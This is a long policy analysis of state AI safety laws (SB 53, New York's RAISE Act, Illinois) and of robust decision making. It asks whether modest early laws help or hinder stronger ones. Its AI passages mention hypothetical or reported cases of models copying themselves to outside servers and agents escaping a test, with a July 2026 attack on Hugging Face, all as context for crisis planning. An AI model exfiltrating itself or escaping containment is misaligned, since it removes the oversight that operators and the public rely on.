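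Research on climate policy gives some support to the worry that a weak law can hinder a stronger one. Survey respondents were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a much milder measure, which would sign households up for green electricity by default. In one experiment, support for the tax fell from 70% to 55%. Graduates of a public policy school showed a similar drop when they considered the mild measure first. The drop disappeared when researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve, and telling them barely reduced support for that measure. If AI policy works the same way, advocates of a modest law could avoid much of this loss of support for a stronger one by admitting that their law is modest.

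Voluntary promises can have the same effect as mild laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. This is more of a concern for the White House Accord, which most of the leading American AI companies joined, than for SB 53.

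Early steps can also build support for a stronger law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which news that companies had changed their practices could raise support for a law requiring the change, depending on people's politics. In California, the law's failure to cover the July 2026 attack led to calls for a wider one. A visible failure seems to end false reassurance fairly quickly, but gaps that no incident exposes could last for years.

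### Seat belts, smoking and carbon prices

Many US states began with "secondary" seat belt laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. A "primary" law lets them stop the car for the seat belt alone. By January 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws, and 18 jurisdictions had upgraded from secondary ones (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2007). In several early cases, legislators deleted the restriction on police and left most of the old law alone. These cases are the best example of how a weak law can help a stronger one by giving legislators a text to amend.

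However, the upgrades took a long time. By NHTSA's count, 15 states still had secondary laws in August 2020. There is also no good comparison group, because New Hampshire was the only state without a belt law for adults. Nobody can tell how many states would have gone straight to a primary law if a secondary law had not been available.

Smoking laws had a worse history. In the 1990s, many states adopted weak smoking restrictions with long lists of exemptions and barred cities from passing stricter ones, which is called preemption. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health*, explain that tobacco companies lobbied for preemption because they had more influence over state governments than over local ones. At the end of 2001, the 18 states with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking laws each, compared with 81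 in other states, but the numbers varied so much between states that the gap could be due to chance. Smokers in the states with preemption were also less supportive of smoke-free places, perhaps because they had never lived under a local ban or heard their town debate one.

*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tracked preemption laws from 1999 to 2021 and found less local lawmaking while preemption was in force. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after the state repealed it. Changing attitudes to smoking may have caused both the repeal and the local laws. Still, preemption directly blocks stronger rules, rather than only making them less popular as regulation fatigue does.

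Climate policy offers more encouraging, though limited, evidence. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined large emitters that eventually adopted a national carbon price and found that all of them did so late, after other climate policies. This is consistent with the theory in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* that less efficient early policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones. But the sample leaves out any countries that adopted weak policies and stopped there.

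### Preemption of state AI laws

The AI equivalent of the 1990s smoking laws would be an act of Congress that copied a modest state law and barred states from going further. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot void a state law the way an act of Congress can. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, Lapowsky reported that some people had proposed SB 53 as the model for a national standard.

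A preemptive federal version of SB 53 could remove New York's shorter reporting deadline and Illinois's audits, and stop California from adopting its own November recommendations. State laws make this more likely because they give Congress a ready text, and the differences between them give companies a reason to ask for a single rule. But a weak law does not automatically lead to preemption. Tobacco campaigners learned to ask for clauses that expressly preserved local powers, and AI advocates could ask Congress for the same.

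### How a weak standard can lower safety

A weak rule might also reduce safety at once, before anyone considers a stronger law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a model of two companies. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a field such as health care. They act in this order:

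1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one company or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rule.
2. The generalist decides how much performance and safety to build in, or quits.
3. The specialist adds more of either, or quits.
4. The product earns revenue that rises with its performance and safety, and the companies split it in a fixed proportion.

In a simple example from the paper, two companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and adding x units costs x². Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the choice of safety. Without regulation, each company maximizes 0.5x − x², so it adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5.

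Now suppose that the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can now add no safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The generalist's profit from safety then rises from 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and total safety falls to 0.4. The table gives the results for other rules.

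| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.060 |
| Generalist 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Generalist 0.30, specialist 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

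With these numbers, a safety minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, and the specialist stays in business because its profit from performance covers the loss. When the law sets suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more, because each gains from the other's extra safety, which neither could count on without the law.

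The paper proves that some weak law backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. Weak laws also backfired in simulations where the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue. A weak law can backfire when it covers both companies, but never when it covers only the generalist.

The result depends on the generalist moving first and trusting the specialist to comply. It also assumes that specialists only add safety, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model can make it less safe. Their analysis centers on one generalist and one specialist. If there were several generalists, one that cut back on safety might lose customers to a rival with a safer model. They leave the effect of competition open.

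SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 regulate frontier developers, which are the generalists in the model, so the model gives little reason to fear that these laws will backfire. It is a better argument against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI. The model doesn't include later legislation, so it can't be used to estimate c.

### Taking the bill on offer or waiting

In June 2025, no state had a law against catastrophic AI risks, and RAISE had passed New York's legislature but still needed the governor's signature. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) criticized three writers who wanted such rules but opposed the actual bills. Kevin Frazier had objected that RAISE used vague words such as "unreasonable", that its fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the state would enforce it badly, and that there might not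 be enough auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had raised similar objections to SB 1047. They also preferred federal law, partly because one state's attitude to risk may not represent the country's.

Salib replied that most of these objections apply to any law, and that someone who rejects a bill should be able to describe a better one and give a reason to expect Congress to pass it. Salib considered the average AI bill "horrible" and thought waiting would probably bring a worse law or none. A single state law could not create a confusing patchwork, Salib argued, and Congress could still preempt state laws if a patchwork developed later. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and Salib considered its four-year term a very long time in AI.

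Legislators learn more about AI every year, and a poor law can be hard to remove, as Romano argues about finance. This is a stronger argument for waiting than the objections to particular clauses. Waiting makes sense if legislators learn what they need before the danger arrives and then act on it, which is most plausible if a clear warning is coming. If the warning is weak or never comes, waiting may mean having no law at all, so Salib's argument is strongest in those scenarios.

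Salib's prediction was right about Congress, which had passed no AI safety statute by December 2026, but less accurate about the executive branch, which halted two leading models in June 2026. Salib's argument that Congress could always preempt state laws later is less comforting to someone who hopes those laws will grow stronger.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

SB 1047 never became law, so its influence on SB 53 is not evidence about what early laws do. The sequence looks more like the "door-in-the-face" effect, in which people refuse a large request and then agree to a smaller one. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* found that this effect was also small (a correlation of 0.15) and appeared only when the second request came soon after the first. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Nathan Calvin said in a California State Senate press release that SB 1047 had "inspired a national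 movement", but that was a sponsor's reaction to the veto, before anyone could know whether it had.

New York provides more direct evidence. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of RAISE with that of SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling". RAISE originally applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on training computation, while SB 53's main duties apply to those with over $500 million in revenue. Hochul's proposal would also have removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $1 million.

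The bill's sponsors won back part of what they had lost. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the final deal used SB 53 as its base but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, covered incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, and created a new oversight office. It dropped the release ban and the spending threshold. Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor, said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling".

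SB 53 therefore seems to have made New York's law weaker than the version its legislators had passed. But Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused the new text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Without SB 53 to fall back on, New York might have ended up with no law. Lobbying might have weakened RAISE anyway. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had just run an advertisement against Bores, and one of Lapowsky's sources thought it had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect decisions.

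An exact copy of SB 53 in another state would have added little, because the largest developers already had to obey it in California. The main gain would have been a second attorney general able to punish violations. The provisions that New York and then Illinois added matter more, and Illinois's annual audits revive a requirement that California lost when SB 1047 was vetoed.

These laws show that a modest first law need not stop other states from going slightly further, but they can't show that it caused them to. The three states acted within a year of one another, and their legislators borrowed from the same drafts and faced the same companies, so they are closer to one case than to three independent ones. AI was also improving quickly, which could have led to the later laws even without an earlier one to copy. The sequence leaves out states that considered a similar law and rejected it.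 It also doesn't include a clear disaster, so we can't tell whether, after people had died, a state with a modest law would pass a strict one sooner than a state without.

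## Robust decision making when the scenarios cannot be given probabilities

A policy's expected benefit depends on how likely each warning scenario is, and people's estimates differ widely, as they did between AI experts and the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. People also disagree about how policies work, such as whether a weak law makes a stronger one more likely. Robert Lempert of RAND, an American research organization, calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that people who must decide together do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are or what their actions would lead to.

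Analysts usually settle on probabilities first and then work out which policy is best. Lempert warns that under deep uncertainty, rival forecasts can end in gridlock, and a single precise-looking forecast can leave everyone open to surprise. Robust decision making (RDM) reverses the order by starting with the policies people are considering and looking for the futures in which each would fail. People with very different forecasts may then find they can support the same policy.

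### The steps of RDM

An RDM study has five steps, which analysts often repeat:

1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the uncertain facts they can't control, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain facts, and a computer can work through thousands.
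3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails. Software searches the results for a short description of the futures in which the policy misses its goals. This is called scenario discovery.
4. Compare the trade-offs, for example by showing how likely the bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.
5. Revise the policies to deal with their weak spots, and test them again.

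The aim is a robust policy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures.

An early study by Robalino and Lempert, the main example in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), shows the steps in practice. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize clean technology. The options were a tax, a subsidy, both or neither. Their model simulated producers who choose between cleaner and dirtier energy sources, learn about new technologies from one another, and may make a technology cheaper by adopting it.

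The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations that reproduced the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy use, and in which new technology spread no faster than it ever had. From these, a search program picked 1,611 futures as different from one another as possible. Mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten.

The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options. To choose between them, the researchers focused on the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. The tax alone was best where clean technology spread easily or climate damage was small. The combination was best elsewhere, and where the tax alone was better, the difference was usually small. A computer search of the inputs the researchers had set aside found no futures that would overturn this result.

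Both the tax and the subsidy were adaptive plans, which set out in advance how a policy will change as new information arrives. The tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology had a large enough share of the market, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. Economic growth and market share were the signposts, the measurements officials use to decide when to change the policy.

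RAND uses robust decision making mainly for water supply, energy and coastal protection. For the Colorado River, analysts worked out the best set of water projects for each of many possible futures. A plan could then start with the projects that appeared in most of the sets and delay the others until conditions made them necessary.

### A small stress test of an early law

The formula for an early law's benefit, b = (1 − r)·d + r·h, is simple enough to test in the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that d (the law's full value) is 5 points, but nobody can agree on r (the chance of an equivalent later law) or h (the value of a head start), and that the law counts as a failure if it adds less than 2 points.

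The law fails in about 9% of the combinations of r from 0 to 1 and h from 0 to 5, all of them with r above 0.6 and h below 2. Someone who thinks the law isn't worth having must therefore believe both that a replacement is likely and that a head start is worth little. The record of other fields suggested that r is about 0.5 and h about 2 after a clear disaster, which is just outside the range where the law fails.

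The 9% is a share of the combinations tried, not a probability. The description is also a little too broad, because only about 58% of the combinations inside the zone are failures. Scenario discovery software has to make the same compromise between an exact description and one that people can remember.

### Regret in the invented table

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best available policy. In the invented table, Policy B removes 5 points of risk after a clear warning and Policy A removes 1, so Policy A's regret in that scenario is 4 points.

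| | Clear warning | Weak warning | No warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: reporting law with a staffed agency | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy B: emergency bill, drafted and held ready | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy C: reporting law with standing emergency powers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is C. C isn't the best policy in any single scenario, and its expected benefit is 2.4 points, compared with 2.5 for A, which has the highest. But C is never more than 2 points worse than the best choice in any scenario.

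Another approach is satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, in which the decision maker sets a standard for a good enough result and then chooses the option that meets it under the widest set of circumstances. The choice can depend heavily on that standard, as the table shows.

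| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected benefit with the original probabilities | A | 2.5 points |
| Highest average with equal weights | Three-way tie | 2 points each |
| Best worst case | A | Never below 1 point |
| Best policy in the most scenarios | A | Two of three |
| Minimax regret | C | Never more than 2 points behind |
| Satisficing, at least 1 point | A | Three of three scenarios |
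| Satisficing, at least 3 points | C | Two of three scenarios |

None of these rules selects B on its own, yet B is the best policy for anyone confident that a clear warning is coming. The level of confidence they would need is therefore worth working out.

### When the disagreement about probability matters

Let q be the probability of a clear warning, and divide the rest between a weak warning and none in the original ratio of 5 to 2. The expected benefits are then

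A = (22 − 15q)/7

B = (5 + 30q)/7

C = (15 + 6q)/7

Policy A is best if q is below 1/3, C is best between 1/3 and 5/12 (about 42%), and B is best above that.

| Probability of a clear warning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.97 | 1.06 | 2.21 |
| 30% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 38% | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.47 |
| 60% | 1.86 | 3.29 | 2.66 |

Someone who puts q at 8% and someone who puts it at 30% should both choose A, but someone who puts it at 45% should choose a different policy, even though 30% is closer to 45% than to 8%.

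The expert survey implied a 16% chance of a major harmful event by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. Even if every such event were a clear warning, A would be the best choice for someone who expects dangerous AI by 2031 or 2035. For someone who expects it around 2050, the choice depends on how many of those events would be clear. A would still be slightly better if half were, which would make q 31%, but B would be much better if all were.

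The threshold between A and C stays at 1/3 regardless of how the remaining probability is split between a weak warning and no warning. The comparisons with B depend on that split. C beats B only if a weak warning is more likely than a clear one, and B can beat A when q is 30% if most of the remaining futures have no warning.

The scores matter as much as the probabilities, so people who argue about q may be arguing about the wrong number. If A removed 3.5 points after a weak warning instead of 4, the threshold between A and C would fall from 33% to about 24%, and C would be the better choice at the original 30%.

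### Changing the list of policies

The revision step can be more useful than any rule for choosing from a fixed list. A and B fail in different scenarios, and advocates in the example could pass a reporting law while keeping an emergency bill ready. If the two don't interfere, together they remove 5 points after a clear warning, 4 after a weak one and 1 with none. The combination matches the best policy for each scenario and raises the expected benefit to 3.7.

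Passing A might, though, leave legislators tired of regulation and make them resist B. But even if this cut the pair's benefit after a clear warning from 5 points to 3, the pair's largest regret would be 2, the same as C's, and its expected benefit would be 3.1. The larger obstacle is effort, since a group with two employees may have to choose between A and B.

RDM also borrows from assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false. One such assumption behind B is that legislators will act after a clear disaster, but Congress did not act after the Sandy Hook shooting. Planners can then take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it doesn't. Building support in both parties before a disaster would be a shaping action for B, and passing A would be a hedge.

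An adaptive plan for AI policy would also name signposts. California's legislature can vote in 2027 on the recommendations that followed the July 2026 incident. If it rejects them, r after a weak warning is probably low, and advocates in other states have more reason to pass early laws. If a bill in Congress to override state AI laws leaves committee, advocates could switch to defending those laws.

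Signposts work only if people can see them in time. The public did not learn about the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May 2026 until after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies have reasons to keep the most informative signs private, so a plan that relies on those signs needs some kind of reporting law. The scores may understate this benefit of A.

### Attempts to apply this to AI

Several people have argued for using these methods on AI policy, but nobody appears to have published an RDM model of it.

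Mengesha (2026) makes the fullest argument, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. He observes that companies' safety policies are almost entirely about prevention. A company may have promised to stop a release if a model passes some danger threshold. But the policies don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself to outside servers and then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In a crisis like that, AI companies, cloud providers and governments would be having some of the most important conversations for the first time.

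Mengesha thinks these organizations can prepare together without agreeing on the risk, because each can say what it would do if a certain event occurred. In experiments on climate cooperation, when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they all wanted to. Their doubts about one another made contributing less worthwhile. Sharing plans in this way might reduce those doubts.

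Mengesha's proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for each relevant scenario. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it has set aside.
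3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplication and conflicts. The scenarios could be open to almost anyone, but only the authority and the organizations involved would see the plans.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need to change.

A company might have to post a bond to discourage it from making empty promises, and it would lose the bond if the trigger in its plan occurred and it did nothing. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

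The registry would probably help most after a clear warning, when many organizations have to act within days. It could also help after a weak warning, if someone had written down beforehand that a certain event should trigger action. In July 2026, a plan for agents that escape from a test might have named someone for Hugging Face to call, if the panel had thought of that scenario.

Mengesha admits that the scenarios might be badly chosen, that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that filed plans might create false confidence. Mengesha still argues that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later. This is probably true of a voluntary exercise. It is less certain for a registry that rewards companies with lighter regulation, because they would get the reward now, but only a crisis would show the public whether their plans were any good.

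*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to assumption-based planning. This report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the assumptions behind five proposals: OpenAI's account of its own approach, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulating frontier AI, SB 1047, and a framework from members of Congress.

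All five proposals assume that companies' disclosures are useful and that developers, users and governments need ways to share information. Four assume that the government has enough technical talent, and four assume that there are independent auditors able to examine frontier models. The proposals differ much more in their assumptions about which technical measures work. Only SB 1047 assumes that a developer can shut down a model completely.

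Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to keep their options open by investing in what the proposals have in common. A government that trains AI specialists and sets up channels for sharing information will be better placed whichever proposal it later adopts. This is a kind of robustness to the choice of proposal, rather than to how the future unfolds. If an assumption shared by all the proposals is wrong, they all fail together. Narayanan and colleagues also note that independent auditing of AI is still poorly developed.

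The report doesn't cover when governments should act, because the proposals rarely discussed it. This is the most important omission for the argument about SB 1047, since both commenters' claims were really about what a law does before and after a warning.

RAND has applied a related method to AI, though without a model. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in June 2024 with 12 participants, including two former members of Congress. The participants imagined themselves in 2045, in one of two worlds where AI had gone well, and worked backward to the steps that had led there. They also studied how earlier technologies had affected jobs, growth and monopoly. The organizers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios, so the workshop can't show which policies would still work if AI went badly. *Decision Making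 under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for methods like RDM and argues that relying on predictions can undermine public trust.

Other writers recommend parts of the approach. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early, scale up their response and adapt it as conditions change. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post, argues for applying deep-uncertainty methods to AI, partly because people and machines affect one another as parts of a single system.

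AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test that needs no computer. Anyone who favors a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. Shear's question about SB 1047 was a request for such a story. Writing a story can reveal a missing step that would not show up in a table of scores, but one good story shows only that a policy can work, not how often it would.

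### Whether a model would help

Robust decision making (RDM) grew partly out of an argument at RAND about models that can't predict. In 1982, while British ships were sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics there challenged advocates of combat simulations to forecast the war. The advocates declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

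RDM's defenders answer that a model can be useful without representing the world exactly. It can show which assumptions lead to which results, so people learn what they would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. The carbon study did this with a model whose emissions forecasts varied tenfold.

But the carbon model had to match 50 years of data. AI policy has almost no comparable data, because there has been no AI catastrophe, no clear warning shot and only a handful of laws. A simulation of warning shots would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions. Running it 10,000 times would not add evidence and might make guesses look like findings. If several advocacy groups relied on the same model, they would all make the same mistakes.

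For now, small models seem the better choice. The test of r and h above takes a few lines of arithmetic, and readers can see which assumption produced the result. A larger simulation would be more useful for parts of the problem that have data, such as how long legislatures take to pass laws or how quickly investigators trace cyberattacks.

### Probabilities through the back door

Anyone who says that a policy does well in most futures has to count the futures, and the count depends on how the analyst divides them up. This is a problem for RDM, which is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, because a different division can change which policy scores best even when nothing about the world has changed. Suppose an analyst splits the clear warning into a cyberattack and a pandemic, with the same scores for both. With equal weights for the four scenarios, B now has the highest average,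 at 2.75 points. If the analyst splits the weak warning instead, A has the highest average, at 2.5.

Minimax regret does not have this problem, because listing a scenario twice leaves the largest regret the same. But it does depend on which scenarios are listed. Leaving out a far-fetched future treats it as impossible, while including it may let that one scenario determine the choice of policy.

Analysts can also test the policies against every possible assignment of probabilities to the three scenarios, counting each assignment equally. A has the highest expected benefit in 51% of these assignments, B in 43% and C in 6%. But if an expected benefit of 2 points is good enough, C reaches it in 56%, B in 45% and A in 44%.

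Mogensen and Thorstad compare these two ways of counting to elections in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Starr's domain criterion, which chooses the policy that is best under the most sets of probabilities, is like plurality voting. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

The comparison with voting gives a reason to prefer satisficing. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy to a tax alone. If a second, slightly different subsidy plan is added, those voters may split 30 to 30, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most of them would support both subsidy plans, and the tax alone would lose. In the same way, if there are two similar versions of a reporting law, each could rank first under only some of the probabilities that favor such a law.

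Percentages like these still require a rule for counting sets of probabilities, and a rule that counts them equally looks a lot like a probability itself. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage that someone who attaches weights to different sets of probabilities can average them into a single probability for each scenario. Here the average is one third each, which makes the expected benefits of A, B and C equal. C would then lead only because 2 points was chosen as good enough.

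One possible reply is that the evidence is vague and the whole collection of sets represents what it supports. No single set is the true one, so a weight on one set isn't the chance that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether this reply works, because writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones. They think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures instead, since exactly one future will happen.

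A more practical reply comes from Lempert and coauthors, who wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. If so, the 56% is useful for discussion but does not settle which policy is best. But someone still has to choose a policy, and they will use some rule to do it, even if they don't state it.

### Options that nobody would choose

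Minimax regret has another weakness, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds Policy D, an inspection program that removes 5 points of risk if no warning comes and does nothing otherwise. Regret with no warning then rises from 1 to 5 for B and C, and from 0 to 4 for A. A's largest regret stays the same, because its regret after a clear warning was already at least 4. D's largest regret is 5. Adding D, which the rule does not pick, therefore changes the choice from C to A, even though no score for A, B or C has changed.

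A defender can say that D shows how much a better policy could do when no warning comes. That is a reason to design a better policy for that scenario, but it doesn't justify preferring A to C if D is unavailable.

RDM studies often count the futures in which a policy's regret is small, rather than using strict minimax regret. If small means 2 points or less, policy C passes in all three scenarios before policy D is added and in two afterward. Policy A passes in two before and one afterward, so C stays ahead, but adding other policies could still change the order. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to decide what is good enough. Scoring each policy by its own benefit prevents such changes in order.

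### Policies that change the scenario

The regret table assumes that the choice of policy doesn't affect which scenario occurs. But Policy A might affect it, by exposing an incident that would otherwise stay hidden. Comparing A and C in the "no warning" scenario then makes little sense, because under A the exposed incident would have been a warning.

RDM's first step can avoid this problem by defining futures only by facts that the policy can't control. The no-warning scenario becomes two futures, one with a hidden incident that someone could expose and one with nothing to find. With the risks assumed earlier, exposing the incident lowers the risk from 30 points to 16, so A is worth 14 points in the first future. B and C are worth nothing there if neither exposes the incident.

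This reverses the minimax result. C's largest regret rises from 2 to 14, while A's stays at 4. If exposure lowered the risk only to 22, a more cautious assumption, C's largest regret would be 8, still twice A's. A is the minimax choice whenever exposing a hidden incident is worth more than 4 points. C therefore looked safest partly because the original scenarios did not show one of the main purposes of a staffed agency, which is to expose hidden incidents.

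### Expected value or robustness

Some philosophers would keep expected value even under deep uncertainty. John Broome, whose work on climate policy Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but he advises us to make our best guess and "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". The usual objection is that the best policy under one guess may be terrible under another that fits the evidence equally well. The forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* accepts expected value for comparing health charities backed by good evidence, but argues that it is often the wrong tool for the far future.

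Minimax regret can be unreasonable in the opposite way, because it ignores probability completely. If everyone agreed that a clear warning had only a 1% chance, the rule would still choose C from the original list to guard against that case, even though A would be worth 3.12 points and C only 2.15.

There is also no track record to settle the matter. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too new for anyone to have seen how its long-term decisions turned out. Existing studies look at how people use and perceive the tools. Expected value has no such record for century-long policies either.

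The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests. The thresholds for q come from the expected value formula, but both camps can use them. Someone who trusts a single best guess can check how wrong it would have to be to change which policy is best, and someone who rejects single guesses can compare the thresholds with a range. If every serious estimate of q is between 8% and 31%, A is best throughout, and there is no reason to choose C for its protection. If estimates run from 20% to 60%, A could fall up to 1.43 points short of the best policy and B up to 1.14, but C never more than 0.63. C is then a sensible compromise, at least until someone finds a way to pass a reporting law while keeping an emergency bill ready.
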